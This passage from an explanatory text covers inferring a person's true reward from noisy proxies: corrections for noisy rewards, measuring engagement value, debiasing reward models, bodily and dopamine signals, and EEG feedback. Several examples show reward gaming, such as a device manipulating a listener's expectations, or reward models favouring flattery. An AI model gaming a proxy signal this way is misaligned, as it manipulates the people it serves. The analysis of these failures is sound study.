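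In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) correct each reading separately, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can treat the results as rewards. If the signal fires with probability 0.8 when the listener is pleased and 0.3 when they are not, each firing becomes 1.4 and each silence becomes −0.6. The average is then 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 when the listener is pleased and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 when they are not. These averages are correct, although no single corrected value is a sensible measure of pleasure. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the best return available after each action, still finds the optimal policy.

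The same idea works for more than two reward levels. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that a reward at level j produces reading k. If R is the vector of true reward levels and C is invertible, the corrected values are C⁻¹R. Suppose pleasure can be 0, 5 or 9, and the sensor reports it correctly except that it shows a 5 as a 0 one time in five. A track that always gives 5 has an average reading of 4, so the device instead chooses a shuffle between 0 and 9, which averages 4.5. The correction leaves readings of 0 and 9 unchanged and turns each reading of 5 into 6.25. The track that always gives 5 then averages 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, so the device chooses it.

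For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals are more accurate but require a larger matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalises the model so that the noisy readings can be continuous too.

The correction needs more readings when the device reports success almost as often after a failure as after a success. If it reports success at a rate of 0.3 after a failure and 0.8 after a success, it needs about 380 readings to estimate a success probability of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05. If the rates are 0.3 and 0.35, the correction divides by 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the same precision takes about 35,000 readings. A small gap between the rates also magnifies mistakes in them. If the lower rate is really 0.31 and the designer assumes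 0.30, the estimate is 0.608 with the wide gap and 0.68 with the narrow one. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. For two reward levels, the determinant is the gap between the rates.

When the matrix is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it from the readings. For each state and action, they take the most common reading as the true reward and count how often the others appear. This requires the true reward to be always the same for a given state and action. Otherwise, if the sensor fires on 60% of a track's plays, the listener could have liked 60% of them and the sensor made no errors, or the listener could have liked all of them and the sensor missed 40%.

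On five Atari games with 10% artificial noise in the rewards, agents trained on rewards corrected in this way scored on average 84.6% higher than agents trained on the noisy rewards. At 30% noise, the average gain was 80.8%, but the correction did not improve scores on two of the five games.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that learn mathematics from a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. A common training method takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This normalization cancels any positive affine correction, so Cai and colleagues skip it and use the corrected scores directly in the update.

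In one test, the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, which breaks the assumption of constant error rates. The model solved 20.3% of problems at the first attempt before training, 17.6% after training on the raw verdicts, and 31.2% or 31.9% after training with either of the two corrections that Cai and colleagues propose. This large gain more likely comes from how the training method handles the scores, including the step that the corrected versions skip, than from a better target. Both corrections only shift and positively rescale the verdicts, which leaves the average direction of learning unchanged in the idealised update that the paper analyses. A correction based on average error rates also can't remove the verifier's bias towards certain formats.

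### One trusted response

A social network cannot easily measure the error rates of every click, reply and share. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, instead rely on an anchor, a signal whose relation to the latent reward the designer knows in advance. They studied Twitter notifications selected by a machine-learning system. The latent reward V is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not, and the anchor A is whether the user clicks a button labelled "See less often".

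Milli and colleagues represent the behaviours as a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it. They make three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued notifications.
2. No arrow leads from the button to another behaviour, which is plausible because pressing it is usually the last thing a user does.
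3. Once a user has pressed the button, the other direct causes of pressing it (having seen, clicked or opened the notification) give no further information about value.

Their identification theorem uses the first assumption. For any combination b of the other behaviours,

P(b, A = 1) = P(b, V = 0) P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) + P(b, V = 1) P(A = 1 | b, V = 1).

A similar equation holds for A = 0. The left-hand sides come from the data. If the designer knows how often users press the button in each case, the only unknowns are P(b, V = 0) and P(b, V = 1), and the two equations determine them. This is the sensor correction applied to every combination of behaviours.

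Under the second assumption, the pressing rates depend only on whether the user values the notification and whether they saw, clicked or opened it. The third allows Milli and colleagues to calculate these rates from the share of notifications that users value, the probability that a user who presses values the notification, and how often users see, click and open valued and unvalued notifications.

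For example, suppose users never press the button on notifications they value, and press it on 4% of those they click but don't value. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.4/4 = 10% of those were not valued, so a reply indicates value with probability 90%. If they press it on 1.4% of all the notifications they click, a click indicates value with probability 1 − 1.4/4 = 65%.

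Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all notifications and never value one on which they press "See less often". To estimate how often users click on valued and unvalued notifications, they compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that an algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that value affects behaviour in the same way in both sets. If users clicked on 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones, the implied click rates would be 2% for unvalued notifications and 8% for valued ones, since 2% and 8% average to 5%.

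The comparison is the weakest part of the method. Milli and colleagues call it a heuristic and warn that an algorithm designed to attract clicks may raise them for reasons unrelated to value. The model would then wrongly count the extra clicks as evidence of value. The assumed overall share of valued notifications matters much less. If users never press the button on something they value, the inferred probability that a notification has no value is proportional to the assumed share of notifications without value. Changing that share therefore rescales the scores but keeps their order.

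Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of the network to three days of data. The table shows the probability of value they inferred after some of the behaviours, before they replaced impossible results with 0.

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given value | Clicking and opening do not affect use of the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
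| Clicking | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marking as a favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The negative numbers arise because the independence assumptions are wrong. Users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they first needed to find out what it contained. If the model uses a pressing rate of 1% for all unvalued notifications, whether or not users clicked them, the 1.4% rate after a click gives a probability of value of 1 − 1.4/1 = −40%.

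The full model can also account for combinations of behaviours. Spending a long time in the app indicates value with probability 0.91 if the user entered by opening the notification on their phone, but only 0.64 if they clicked it while already in the app. A fixed score for each behaviour could not capture this difference.

Since nobody had measured value directly, Milli and colleagues turned to the standards for psychological tests, which list five kinds of evidence for a measure's validity:

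- whether it covers everything the concept should include;
- whether people act for the reasons it assumes;
- whether its parts are related as expected;
- whether it agrees with outside measures, such as surveys;
- whether using it has good consequences.

The paper's main test was whether every behaviour except opting out raised the probability of value above 50%, and whether a favourite counted for more than a click. The full model passed, but this is limited support because some of its arrows were added after an earlier version without them failed the same test. There was a good reason to add them, but the expected results were used to choose the model, so they cannot independently confirm it. A survey asking users which notifications they valued would have been a stronger test.

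### Three signals without an anchor

A device with several signals can sometimes learn their error rates without an anchor, except for one shared choice of direction. Suppose the reward is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Signal i fires with probability aᵢ when the reward is 0 and aᵢ + dᵢ when it is 1. The difference dᵢ is the signal's sensitivity, and it is negative if the signal fires less often when the reward is higher. If the signals are independent given the reward, they vary together only because the reward affects them all. The covariance of any two, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

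Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = dᵢdⱼp(1 − p).

With two signals, there is one covariance and no way to divide it between them. With three, the device can combine the covariances so that the other two sensitivities cancel:

Cov(y₁, y₂) × Cov(y₁, y₃) / Cov(y₂, y₃) = d₁²p(1 − p).

Suppose the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and success and failure are equally likely. The covariances are 0.075, 0.05 and 0.06. The device calculates 0.075 × 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.0625, and dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives d₁² = 0.25. So d₁ is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the signs of the other two.

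The device can estimate p from the signals themselves. The average product of the three signals' deviations from their means is d₁d₂d₃p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Squaring this and dividing by the product of the three pairwise covariances cancels the sensitivities and leaves (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)]. This ratio is the same for p and 1 − p, so it narrows p to two candidates. Once p is chosen, the average of each signal gives its aᵢ. The only remaining ambiguity is which value of the reward to call success, and knowing the direction of one signal resolves it.

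When all the rates are known, the signals combined can be much more informative than any one alone. In the example, if a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of pleasure is 73% given only that the first signal fired, and 96% given that all three fired.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) proves that, for any known number of hidden classes, the data determine each class's frequency and signal probabilities up to relabelling if there are enough signals and they are independent given the class. The proof combines the signals into three groups and applies Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three variables. The result is "generic", meaning that it can fail only for exceptional parameter values, such as a sensitivity of exactly zero. The number of on-off signals sufficient for the result grows only with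 the logarithm of the number of classes.

Having fewer unknowns than observable quantities does not guarantee that a model is identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite an example with three classes and four on-off signals, where the model has 14 unknowns and the data have 15 free probabilities, yet infinitely many parameter values fit equally well. Even when the classes are identifiable, the data do not determine how much reward each one represents, which matters when there are three or more.

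Shared causes, which make signals vary together for reasons other than the reward, are a more common problem. Suppose the listener is tired half the time, regardless of whether the music pleases them, and tiredness lowers each signal's chance of firing by 0.3. This adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.0225 to every covariance, and the device estimates the first sensitivity as 0.585 instead of 0.5. If the signals responded only to tiredness, with sensitivities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, their covariances would be the same as in the original example, and the device would accurately recover the listener's tiredness instead of their pleasure.

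A fourth signal makes it possible to detect some violations. If the signals have a single common cause, Cov(y₁, y₂) × Cov(y₃, y₄) must equal Cov(y₁, y₃) × Cov(y₂, y₄), and a second cause usually breaks this equality. But the equality also holds if tiredness is the only common cause, so this check cannot detect that the device has found the wrong variable.

### Proxies for a hidden cause

A hidden shared cause does less harm if other observations reveal enough about it. Suppose a doctor gives a strong treatment mainly to frail patients, and nobody records frailty. The treatment cures 30% of frail patients and 90% of robust ones. Every patient has two alarm readings, one from the day before treatment and one from just before it. Both readings and the doctor's choice depend only on frailty.

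Among treated patients with an alarm the day before, 74% have another before treatment and 36% recover. Among those with no alarm the day before, the figures are 56% and 54%. We look for scores h₁ for an alarm before treatment and h₀ for no alarm that reproduce both recovery rates:

0.74h₁ + 0.26h₀ = 0.36 and 0.56h₁ + 0.44h₀ = 0.54.

The solution is h₁ = 0.1 and h₀ = 1.1. These scores also have the correct average within each hidden group. If frail patients have an alarm 80% of the time, their average score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.3. If half of all patients have an alarm before treatment, the average score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.6, so treating everyone would cure 60% of patients. Yet if the two groups of treated patients are equally large, only 45% of the patients who were treated recover.

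*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) extends this approach to sequences of decisions, using past and current observations as the proxies. The method assumes that certain matrices linking the observations and the hidden state are invertible, so that the equations have a unique solution. It fails if the hidden factor is drawn independently at every step, because earlier observations then carry no information about its current value.

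The simulated hospital has four recorded health states and two unrecorded risk profiles. A policy learned with the correction earned about 1.4% more than one learned without it. This result only weakly supports the theorem, because one of the matrices that must be invertible is not square and so has no inverse. It relates four observations to eight combinations of health state and risk profile. The recorded data also include the reward, so the method corrects for a hidden influence on a measured reward and does not recover an unmeasured one.

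### Reward models with spurious features

Developers use people's choices between a language model's answers to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a new answer. The reward model may learn to favour length or flattery because these happened to accompany good answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* gives two sets of conditions under which developers can use the data to separate such features from the rest.

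One result requires a measurement of the unwanted feature, such as the answer's length. It assumes that changing this measurement changes the probability of every event that depends on the spurious factors. The factors that are independent of the measurement are then identifiable up to an invertible transformation, so a learner can keep all their information and discard the rest. However, this treats any factor that depends on the measurement as spurious, so if better answers tend to be longer because they explain more, the method also discards the part of quality that varies with length.

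The other result uses several judges instead of the measurement. Each judge's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors, and the judges' weights must vary enough. The data then identify the factors that all the judges use. These are the right factors only if every judge uses every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences all the judges. If all the judges like flattery, that liking looks the same as a genuine preference, just as tiredness could look like pleasure when it affected every signal.

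The experiments tested the method that uses a measurement. In one of them, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers in training but did so less often in testing. The new model's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model and 49% for random scores.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid having to name the unwanted feature. They split the model's internal representation into two parts, predict the reward from one, and train the other to contain nothing that predicts people's choices. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But if length predicts people's choices in the training data, nothing in this objective moves it into the discarded part. To identify length as spurious, the learner needs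 further information, such as data in which length and quality vary separately.

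## Bodily signals as evidence of reward

Researchers usually learn what a bodily signal means by putting people in a known state and recording what their bodies do. A device that serves someone has to infer the state from the recording instead. This inference can fail even when the state predicts the signal very reliably.

*Inferring Psychological Significance from Physiological Signals* (Cacioppo and Tassinary, 1990) sorts bodily signals by whether each accompanies only one psychological state and whether it does so in every situation.

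| | Also accompanies other states | Accompanies only this state |
|---|---|---|
| In certain situations | Outcome | Marker |
| In every situation | Concomitant | Invariant |

Skin conductance rises with both delight and fear, so a rise is not enough to infer delight. It could still be a marker of delight in a setting where nothing else excites the listener. A device can rely on a marker only in settings where someone has checked it, because only an invariant would let the device infer the state in every setting.

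### Reasoning backwards from a signal

Poldrack (2006), in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, warned about the same problem in brain imaging. Researchers would find a brain area active during a task and conclude that the task involved some mental process, because earlier studies had found the area active during that process. He called this reverse inference. It is weak if many other processes also activate the area. In a database of published experiments, he found that activity in Broca's area, which is known for its role in language, raised the probability that a task involved language from 50% to only 69%.

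Bayes' rule shows how much a signal reveals. Suppose a person watches a machine, 10% of its actions are errors, and a detector attached to the person fires on 80% of errors and 20% of correct actions. In 1,000 actions, it fires on 80 of the 100 errors and 180 of the 900 correct actions. Only 80 of its 260 firings follow an error, so

P(error | firing) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

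Silence is easier to interpret, because the action was correct in 97% of the cases where the detector did not fire. The share of firings that follow an error also depends on the machine's error rate. If half of the machine's actions were errors, 80% of firings would follow an error, but if only 1% were, 4% would. If a machine learned from such a detector, each firing would therefore become less reliable evidence of an error as the machine improved.

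Averages can still rank actions. If an action is wrong with probability e, the detector fires with probability 0.2 + 0.6e, which rises with e. The detector fires 26% of the time for an action that is wrong 10% of the time, and 32% of the time for one that is wrong 20% of the time. With about 460 readings of each action, this difference is twice its standard error. As with the music device's on-off sensor, the ranking is reliable only if the detector's error rates are the same for every action.

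### Arousal and value

Psychologists often describe feelings on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). The listener's pleasure belongs on the valence scale, but several of the easiest signals to record mainly follow arousal.

*Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* (2013) compared the effects of arousal and pleasantness on skin conductance, with ten people in each analysis. Conductance was higher for arousing material, by about 3.4 times the standard error of the difference (F(1, 9) = 11.83), and pleasantness had no significant effect. An analysis of ten people could easily miss a modest effect of pleasantness, but Kosonogov and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 students. If a horrifying picture and a delightful one both raise conductance, then conductance is not a monotone function of value.

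Heart rate was lower for arousing material (F(1, 9) = 25.66) and higher for pleasant material (F(1, 9) = 5.59). Suppose that excitement lowers a listener's heart rate by 3 beats a minute and pleasantness raises it by 1. Their heart rate would then be 2 beats a minute lower during an exciting track they love than during a dull track they dislike. A device could in principle use skin conductance to estimate the excitement, add back the 3 beats and infer the pleasantness from what remained. This would require prior estimates of the size of both effects in that listener.

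Facial reactions are more closely related to valence. *Read My Face* (2020) describes research in which people's facial muscles react involuntarily to pleasant and unpleasant things, even ones they barely perceive. However, arousal changes the strength of these reactions. Suppose a calm track gives a listener a pleasure of 3 and produces a smile of strength 3, while an exciting track gives a pleasure of 2 but arousal doubles the smile's strength from 2 to 4. The smiles correctly show that the listener liked both tracks, but ranking the tracks by smile strength gives the wrong order.

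Outside the laboratory, even the direction of the relation between a bodily signal and reward is uncertain. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that faces reveal emotions. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways, and a scowl may mean only that someone is concentrating. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. A smile could therefore be a useful marker for one listener in one room, but a device could not assume that it means the same thing for another listener or in another setting.

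### Axioms for a prediction error

Dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to communicate, seems to be more directly connected to reward. Caplin and Dean, in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, describe an experiment in which Mirenowicz and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in a thirsty monkey. At first the neurons fired when the monkey received juice. After the monkey learned that a tone came before the juice, they fired at the tone instead of the juice. If no juice followed the tone, their activity dropped at the moment the monkey expected the juice.

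These results ended the simple theory that dopamine measures reward. Many researchers now think that it signals a reward prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. This theory is hard to test because neither the reward nor the expectation is observable. Researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to money or juice, calculate expectations from a learning formula, and test whether brain activity correlates with the resulting errors. If the test fails, either the theory or the formula may be wrong. Even a successful test may be weak evidence for the theory, because when Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, the calculated prediction errors were almost indistinguishable from the reward itself.

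Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, asked instead what the data would have to look like if *any* rewards and expectations made the theory true. A person holds a lottery p, a set of prizes with known probabilities, and then learns which prize z they have won. Let δ(z, p) be the dopamine response. The theory holds if there are numbers r(z) for prizes and r(p) for lotteries, and a function E, such that

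δ(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p)).

The function E must increase with the reward received, decrease with the reward expected, and take the same value whenever the two are equal. A lottery that gives one prize for certain must also have the same number as that prize. Three conditions on the responses follow:

1. If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can give both.
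2. If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from lottery p than from lottery q, so does every other prize that both lotteries can give.
3. Every prize produces the same response when the person was certain to get it.

These axioms distinguish the theory from alternatives. If dopamine measured only surprise, a prize with a 1% chance would produce a larger response than one with a 99% chance. Swapping the chances would reverse the order of the responses, which violates the first axiom. If dopamine measured only the reward received, a certain win and a certain loss would produce different responses, which violates the third.

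Caplin and Dean prove that, with two prizes, the three axioms are also sufficient, so data that satisfy them always fit some set of rewards and expectations. With more prizes, further conditions are necessary.

If data pass the test, then of two prizes from the same lottery, the one with the larger response has the higher reward. When two lotteries yield the same prize, the lottery with the larger response has the lower expected reward. The data rank rewards but do not measure the differences between them, because any increasing transformation of r fits equally well if E first undoes it. The data also do not establish that a larger response means a better outcome, which is assumed in the definition of E. Reversing every response leaves all three axioms satisfied, so a signal that fell when things went better than expected would also pass.

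Caplin and Dean also consider a stricter theory in which a lottery's expected reward is the mathematical average of its prizes' rewards. This assumption would reveal the gaps. Suppose there are three prizes, l, m and h, and that h produces the same response whether it comes from an even chance of m or h or from a lottery with a 70% chance of h and a 30% chance of l. The two lotteries must have the same expected reward, so

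0.5r(m) + 0.5r(h) = 0.7r(h) + 0.3r(l).

This gives r(m) = 0.4r(h) + 0.6r(l). If we set r(l) to 0 and r(h) to 10, r(m) is 4. Repeating this for other prizes would determine the whole reward function up to a positive affine transformation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the same calculation to choices, using indifference instead of equal brain responses. The calculation gives the wrong rewards if people misjudge or distort the probabilities.

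### Which signals pass the test

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) presents an experiment by Caplin, Dean, Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. Fourteen people held lotteries in which they could win or lose $5, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. The experimenters excluded two people who moved too much in the scanner. Because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) cannot measure dopamine itself, they measured blood flow in the nucleus accumbens, which receives signals from many dopamine neurons. The average responses satisfied all three axioms.

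That average treated the data as if they came from one person, so it does not show that any individual's responses would pass. Caplin also noted that the result might combine two signals with different timing and strength. If so, a device reading the area a second earlier or later might measure something else.

*Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the axioms to several brain areas. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate was consistent with a prediction error. Activity in the anterior insula was not, and the researchers concluded that no prediction-error model could account for it, whatever rewards or expectations the model assumed. They suggested that the area might respond to how striking an outcome is. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk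 Prediction Error* (2025) fits this suggestion. It found that the area responded more strongly to a liquid when people had a 50% chance of receiving it than when they were certain to get it, whether the liquid was pleasant or unpleasant. A device that treated insula activity as a measure of reward would therefore record uncertain outcomes as more rewarding, even when they were unpleasant.

*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* used magnetoencephalography, a faster method that records magnetic fields outside the head, and found a signal about 320 milliseconds after the outcome that fitted the axioms reasonably well. The third axiom is the hardest to confirm in any such study because it requires two responses to be equal, and a noisy experiment will often miss a real difference.

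The signals from cheap wearable sensors did much worse. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) tested skin conductance, pupil size, the time between heartbeats and the depth of breathing. It first combined eight studies with 264 participants, in which one cue preceded an electric shock half the time and another never did. Skin conductance was higher after a shock than after the same cue without one. But it was also higher after an unexpected escape from a shock than after an escape that the person was sure of, whereas it should have been lower if it rose whenever things went worse than expected.

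Surprise does not explain the readings either. When the chance of a shock is 50%, a shock and an escape are equally surprising, but the shock produced the larger response. In a new experiment with 29 people, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a shock at 20%, 50% or 80%. Apart from one isolated difference in the heart signal, the probability had no detectable effect. A larger sample might reveal an effect, but Liu and colleagues argue that the effect would be too small for analysing a single person, which a personal device would have to do. The experiments used only shocks, so responses to pleasant surprises may differ. They also could not test the third axiom, because no cue always led to a shock.

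### Prediction errors as a shaped reward

Suppose a device does have access to a signal that equals the prediction error. It might seem useless as a reward, because it vanishes once a person expects what they get. In fact, maximising its discounted sum can lead to exactly the right policy. Let V(s) be the return that the person expects from state s. The prediction error at one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

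which is the reward after potential shaping, with the expected return as the potential. Every policy's discounted total therefore falls by the same amount, the return V(s₀) that the person expected at the start, and the order of the policies stays the same. For example, suppose a listener always expects a return of 10 from an endless session at γ = 0.9. A track with a pleasure of 1 produces an error of 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and a track with a pleasure of 2 produces an error of 1. Over the whole session, the two tracks give total errors of 0 and 10. Their true returns are 10 and 20, so the difference is the same. The listener's expectations do not have to be accurate, but they do have to be a fixed function of the state.

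The result also requires the signal to reflect *changes* in expectation. Some bodily signals may instead reflect the level of expectation, as when someone smiles throughout a pleasant wait. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of how bad the results can be in that case. An agent must pass through an unpleasant state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. The agent then returns to a state with a reward of 0, which takes a long time to leave.

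Suppose the goal is worth 20, the wait averages 100 steps, and a proxy gives the unpleasant state a reward of 1 because good things usually follow it. Under the proxy, completing the cycle earns 21 in about 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state earns 1 per step. The true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can achieve. A prediction error would not reward staying there, since expectations would not rise.

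### When expectations shift

People's expectations change with experience. Suppose each session is a single song, so the error is the song's pleasure minus the listener's expectation. Suppose also that the expectation then moves halfway towards the pleasure received. A listener who expects 1 and always gets a song worth 2 produces errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. These never add up to more than 2, so the average error approaches zero, as it would if the device always played a song worth 1. Ranking songs by their long-run average signal would therefore fail.

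A discounted total of the errors still works under this particular rule. One extra unit of pleasure raises today's error by 1 and lowers the later ones by 0.5, 0.25 and so on. At a discount of 0.9 per session, those later reductions add up to 0.82, so the total rises by only 0.18, or 18% of the true benefit. This percentage is the same for every song, so the ranking doesn't change, but the signal is much weaker.

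The ranking can change if good and bad surprises have different effects. Suppose a disappointing song lowers the expectation to that song's value immediately, while a good one still raises it only halfway. Starting from an expectation of 1, a device that alternates between songs worth 2 and 1 produces errors that alternate between 1 and −0.5, with a discounted total of 2.89. Always playing the better song totals only 1.82. The true return is 15.3 for alternating and 20 for always playing the better song, so maximising the signal would lead the device to play a disappointing song every second session so that the next one exceeds the listener's expectation.

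Expectations can also depend on things the device doesn't record. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes evidence that the predictions behind dopamine responses draw on context, the structure of the task and the passage of time. The state in the derivation must therefore include whatever the person believes about what comes next. If a device announces a dull song and then plays a good one, the good song will produce a larger error than it would have without the announcement. The announcement should have produced a negative error that cancels this gain, but a device that records only reactions to songs would miss it and learn to announce that the next song will be dull.

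### When the response is curved

Cancellation also fails if the response is a nonlinear function of the error. A neuron that normally fires slowly has more room to speed up than to slow down, so its response to negative errors may be compressed. In the corridor from the discussion of shaping, potentials of 0, 5 and 0 gave 4.5 for the step forward from the start, −5 for the step back and 5 for the step to the goal. Suppose these are prediction errors and the response shrinks every negative one to a quarter of its size. Stepping back then gives −1.25. Walking to the goal still totals 9, but stepping back and forth forever totals (4.5 − 0.9 × 1.25) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 17.8, so the agent never reaches the goal.

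A signal can also follow a curve because the person's valuation of a reward is not proportional to its physical amount. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured how two monkeys valued different amounts of juice by offering them gambles. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger, which implies that an extra drop was worth more at some amounts than at others. Dopamine responses followed the same curve. This is a drawback for an experimenter measuring the amount of juice, but an advantage for a device meant to maximise the juice's value to the monkey. The finding also supports Caplin and Dean's objection to studies that assume reward is proportional to the amount. However, the study tested only two monkeys, and the match does not show that the dopamine response is linear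 in utility.

### Is the brain's reward the right target?

Even a perfect reading of the brain's reward might not measure what a device ought to maximise. In a 2021 conference poster, *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin examines whether AI systems should learn human values from human reward functions. He defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food and certain social interactions have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. People learn to value books or particular friends because of these more basic rewards.

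Butlin proposes that a set of values is a suitable target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. Human reward does fairly well by this standard. A high-reward life would include plenty of food, good relationships (if social rewards depend on real ones) and little physical suffering. Some psychologists and computer scientists argue that people also find progress in learning rewarding in itself, in which case a high-reward life would also involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. Reward is also an attractive target because innate rewards are more fundamental than learned tastes, which depend on a person's circumstances.

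Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism:

- In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the agent's environment, but a person's brain has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. If the "agent" is a part of the brain that receives those signals, direct brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life.
- Pleasure may be the reward itself, or it may only signal a reward or be one kind among several. If it is the reward, a life of simulated experiences could score as highly as a real one, and many philosophers deny that such a life would be good.
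- People seem to have several learning systems, which may use different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may not describe human values well at all. There may then be no single reward function to recover.

A designer can weaken the first two objections by ruling out stimulation and simulation in advance, but this requires a judgment about what makes a life good, which the reward signal does not provide. Experiments can partly test the third. If an area's activity fails the axioms, as the insula's did, that activity is not a prediction error under any reward function. Passing the axioms is weaker evidence, because different areas could pass with different rewards. Caplin himself asked whether the recovered numbers are "rewards" in the ordinary sense, and suggested comparing them with behaviour and with obviously rewarding events.

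Such comparisons may not settle the matter either. Berridge and Robinson argue that dopamine reflects how much someone *wants* a thing, which can differ from how much they like it. If a listener craves a song that no longer gives them any pleasure, a device that chooses songs based on craving will keep playing it.

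## Agents trained on bodily and facial signals

Several research groups have trained agents with signals from people's brains, faces or fingertips. In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew which events were good. They recorded people's responses to those events, trained a reward decoder on the recordings, and added the decoder's output to the task's ordinary reward. Such experiments test whether a calibrated signal helps an agent learn, but not whether an agent can discover an unknown reward.

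### Brain responses to mistakes

When a person notices a mistake, the voltage on their scalp briefly dips. Researchers call this response the error-related potential and record it with electrodes on the head (electroencephalography, or EEG). People produce it without trying, even when they are only watching a machine make a mistake.

The first studies that trained agents this way used the brain response as the only reward, in tasks with two actions and very few states. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, object that the researchers had trained their decoders on the same task or a similar one. Training the decoders this way required knowing the answers the agent was supposed to find.

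Xu and colleagues instead trained their decoder on one game and used it in another. Five people watched an agent play Catch, in which a cart moves sideways to meet a falling egg. The right move is obvious, so the researchers could label each brain response as following a right or a wrong move. They then used the decoder in a maze without retraining it. For a pair of responses, one to a wrong move and one to a right move, it gave the wrong move the higher error score 81% of the time. A decoder trained on the maze did so 89% of the time, and one trained on a third game only 69%.

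In the simplest version, the agent received a penalty whenever the decoder detected an error, which took about 2,070 brain responses per person. To reduce this number, Xu and colleagues showed each person 20 recorded games before the agent began to learn. They fitted a reward function to the decoded responses, assuming that people judge moves by a noisy version of the best policy. In episode n, the agent received the game's own reward for winning plus 3exp(−n/80) times the fitted reward. This method required about 506 responses per person, and they report that the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as without brain signals.

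The weight on the fitted reward starts near 3 and falls to 0.02 after 400 episodes, so the game's reward determines what the agent finally learns. The brain signal only helps the agent learn it sooner.

The decoder also slightly violated the independence assumption. It detected 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong cell, but only 72% of those in which the agent wrongly stayed still. If each detected error carried a fixed penalty, the agent would on average be penalized slightly less for wrongly staying still than for an equally bad move.

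### Replayed brain signals and a robot arm

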